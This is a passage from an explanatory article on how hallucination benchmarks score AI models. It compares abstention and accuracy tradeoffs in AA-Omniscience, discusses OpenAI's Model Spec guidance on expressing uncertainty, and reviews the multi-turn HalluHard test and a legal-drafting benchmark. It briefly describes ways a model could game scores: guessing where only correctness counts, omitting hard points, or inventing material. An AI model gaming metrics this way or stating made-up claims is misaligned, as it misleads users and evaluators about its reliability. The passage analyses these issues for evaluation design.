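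A model that declined every question would therefore earn 5 of the 15 available points, the same as a model that answered every question and got half of them right. On the November figures, Carbon would earn about 10.3 points and Fable 5.1 would earn about 8.4, so this part of the index favours Carbon, the more cautious model, even though Fable 5.1 is more accurate.

Combining the two measures this way can lower a model's index when it gives correct answers instead of abstaining. Suppose Fable 5.1 correctly answered an additional 5% of the questions, all of which it had previously declined. Its higher accuracy would add 0.5 points to the index, but its hallucination rate would rise from 69% to 81%, which would lower the index by about 0.6 points, for a slight net decrease. The net score doesn't have this flaw and would rise from 46 to 51.

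Guessing can still raise a model's score elsewhere in the index. HLE-Diamond, a set of 1,000 difficult questions, also makes up 10% of the index. Its prompt asks the model to state its confidence along with each answer, but the score depends only on whether the answer is correct.

### What developers ask of their models

OpenAI's Model Spec sets out how the company's models should behave. As Kalai and colleagues summarise it, a model should express uncertainty or ask for clarification rather than confidently give information that may be wrong. They also describe abstaining as part of humility, one of OpenAI's core values. The ideal model in *Introducing SimpleQA* answers as many questions as possible correctly, with as few wrong answers as possible.

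Few people would object to rewarding informativeness or accuracy, but these aims don't determine how many correct answers a model should give up to avoid one wrong answer. Carbon and Fable 5.1 differ on this point. A developer can't choose between them without deciding how heavily to penalize errors. Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty in the question itself.

The Model Spec's advice also allows a model that is unsure of a date, for example, to give its best guess and say that it is unsure. This is often more useful than a flat statement or "I don't know", but these tests can't reward it. AA-Omniscience grades answers as correct, wrong, partial or unattempted, with no separate grade for a hedged guess, so its hallucination rate doesn't measure how often a model warned the user about its errors.

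### Longer conversations

Models take AA-Omniscience without tools, whereas many people use chatbots that can search the web. *HalluHard* (2026) is closer to ordinary use. It extends 950 questions about law, research, medicine and coding into conversations of several turns, in which an early mistake can affect later answers. A claim counts as a hallucination if its reference or its content fails a check against the evidence. Claude Opus 4.5, a leading model when the test appeared, hallucinated in more than 30% of cases with web search and in 60% without it. The rate also varied with model capacity, amount of reasoning, conversation turn and type of data.

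Since the benchmark is hard by design, the rates are probably higher than most users would encounter. They also can't show whether a model is evasive, because *HalluHard* classifies the claims that a model makes, and a reply such as "I don't know" contains none. Search may have halved the rate by giving the model better evidence, but the rate would also have fallen if the model found nothing useful and therefore said less. Reporting how much of each question the model answered would help to separate these explanations.

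Some newer tests of professional work require an answer to be both complete and accurate. Artificial Analysis runs one with the legal AI company Harvey, with 120 tasks from 24 areas of legal practice. Three judges check each document against a rubric, and the score is the share of judges who find it meets every criterion. A single material hallucination reduces the task's score to zero. A model therefore can't do well by leaving out difficult points, as it could if only factual precision were measured, or by inventing material to cover them, as it could if only rubric coverage were measured.

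This is stricter than multiplying support by coverage, which Wang and colleagues advised against as a training reward. Such strictness does less harm in a test of a finished product, where a lawyer may need the whole document to be right. But the pass rate alone doesn't show whether the failed documents omitted information or contained invented information. A buyer would need separate counts of each.
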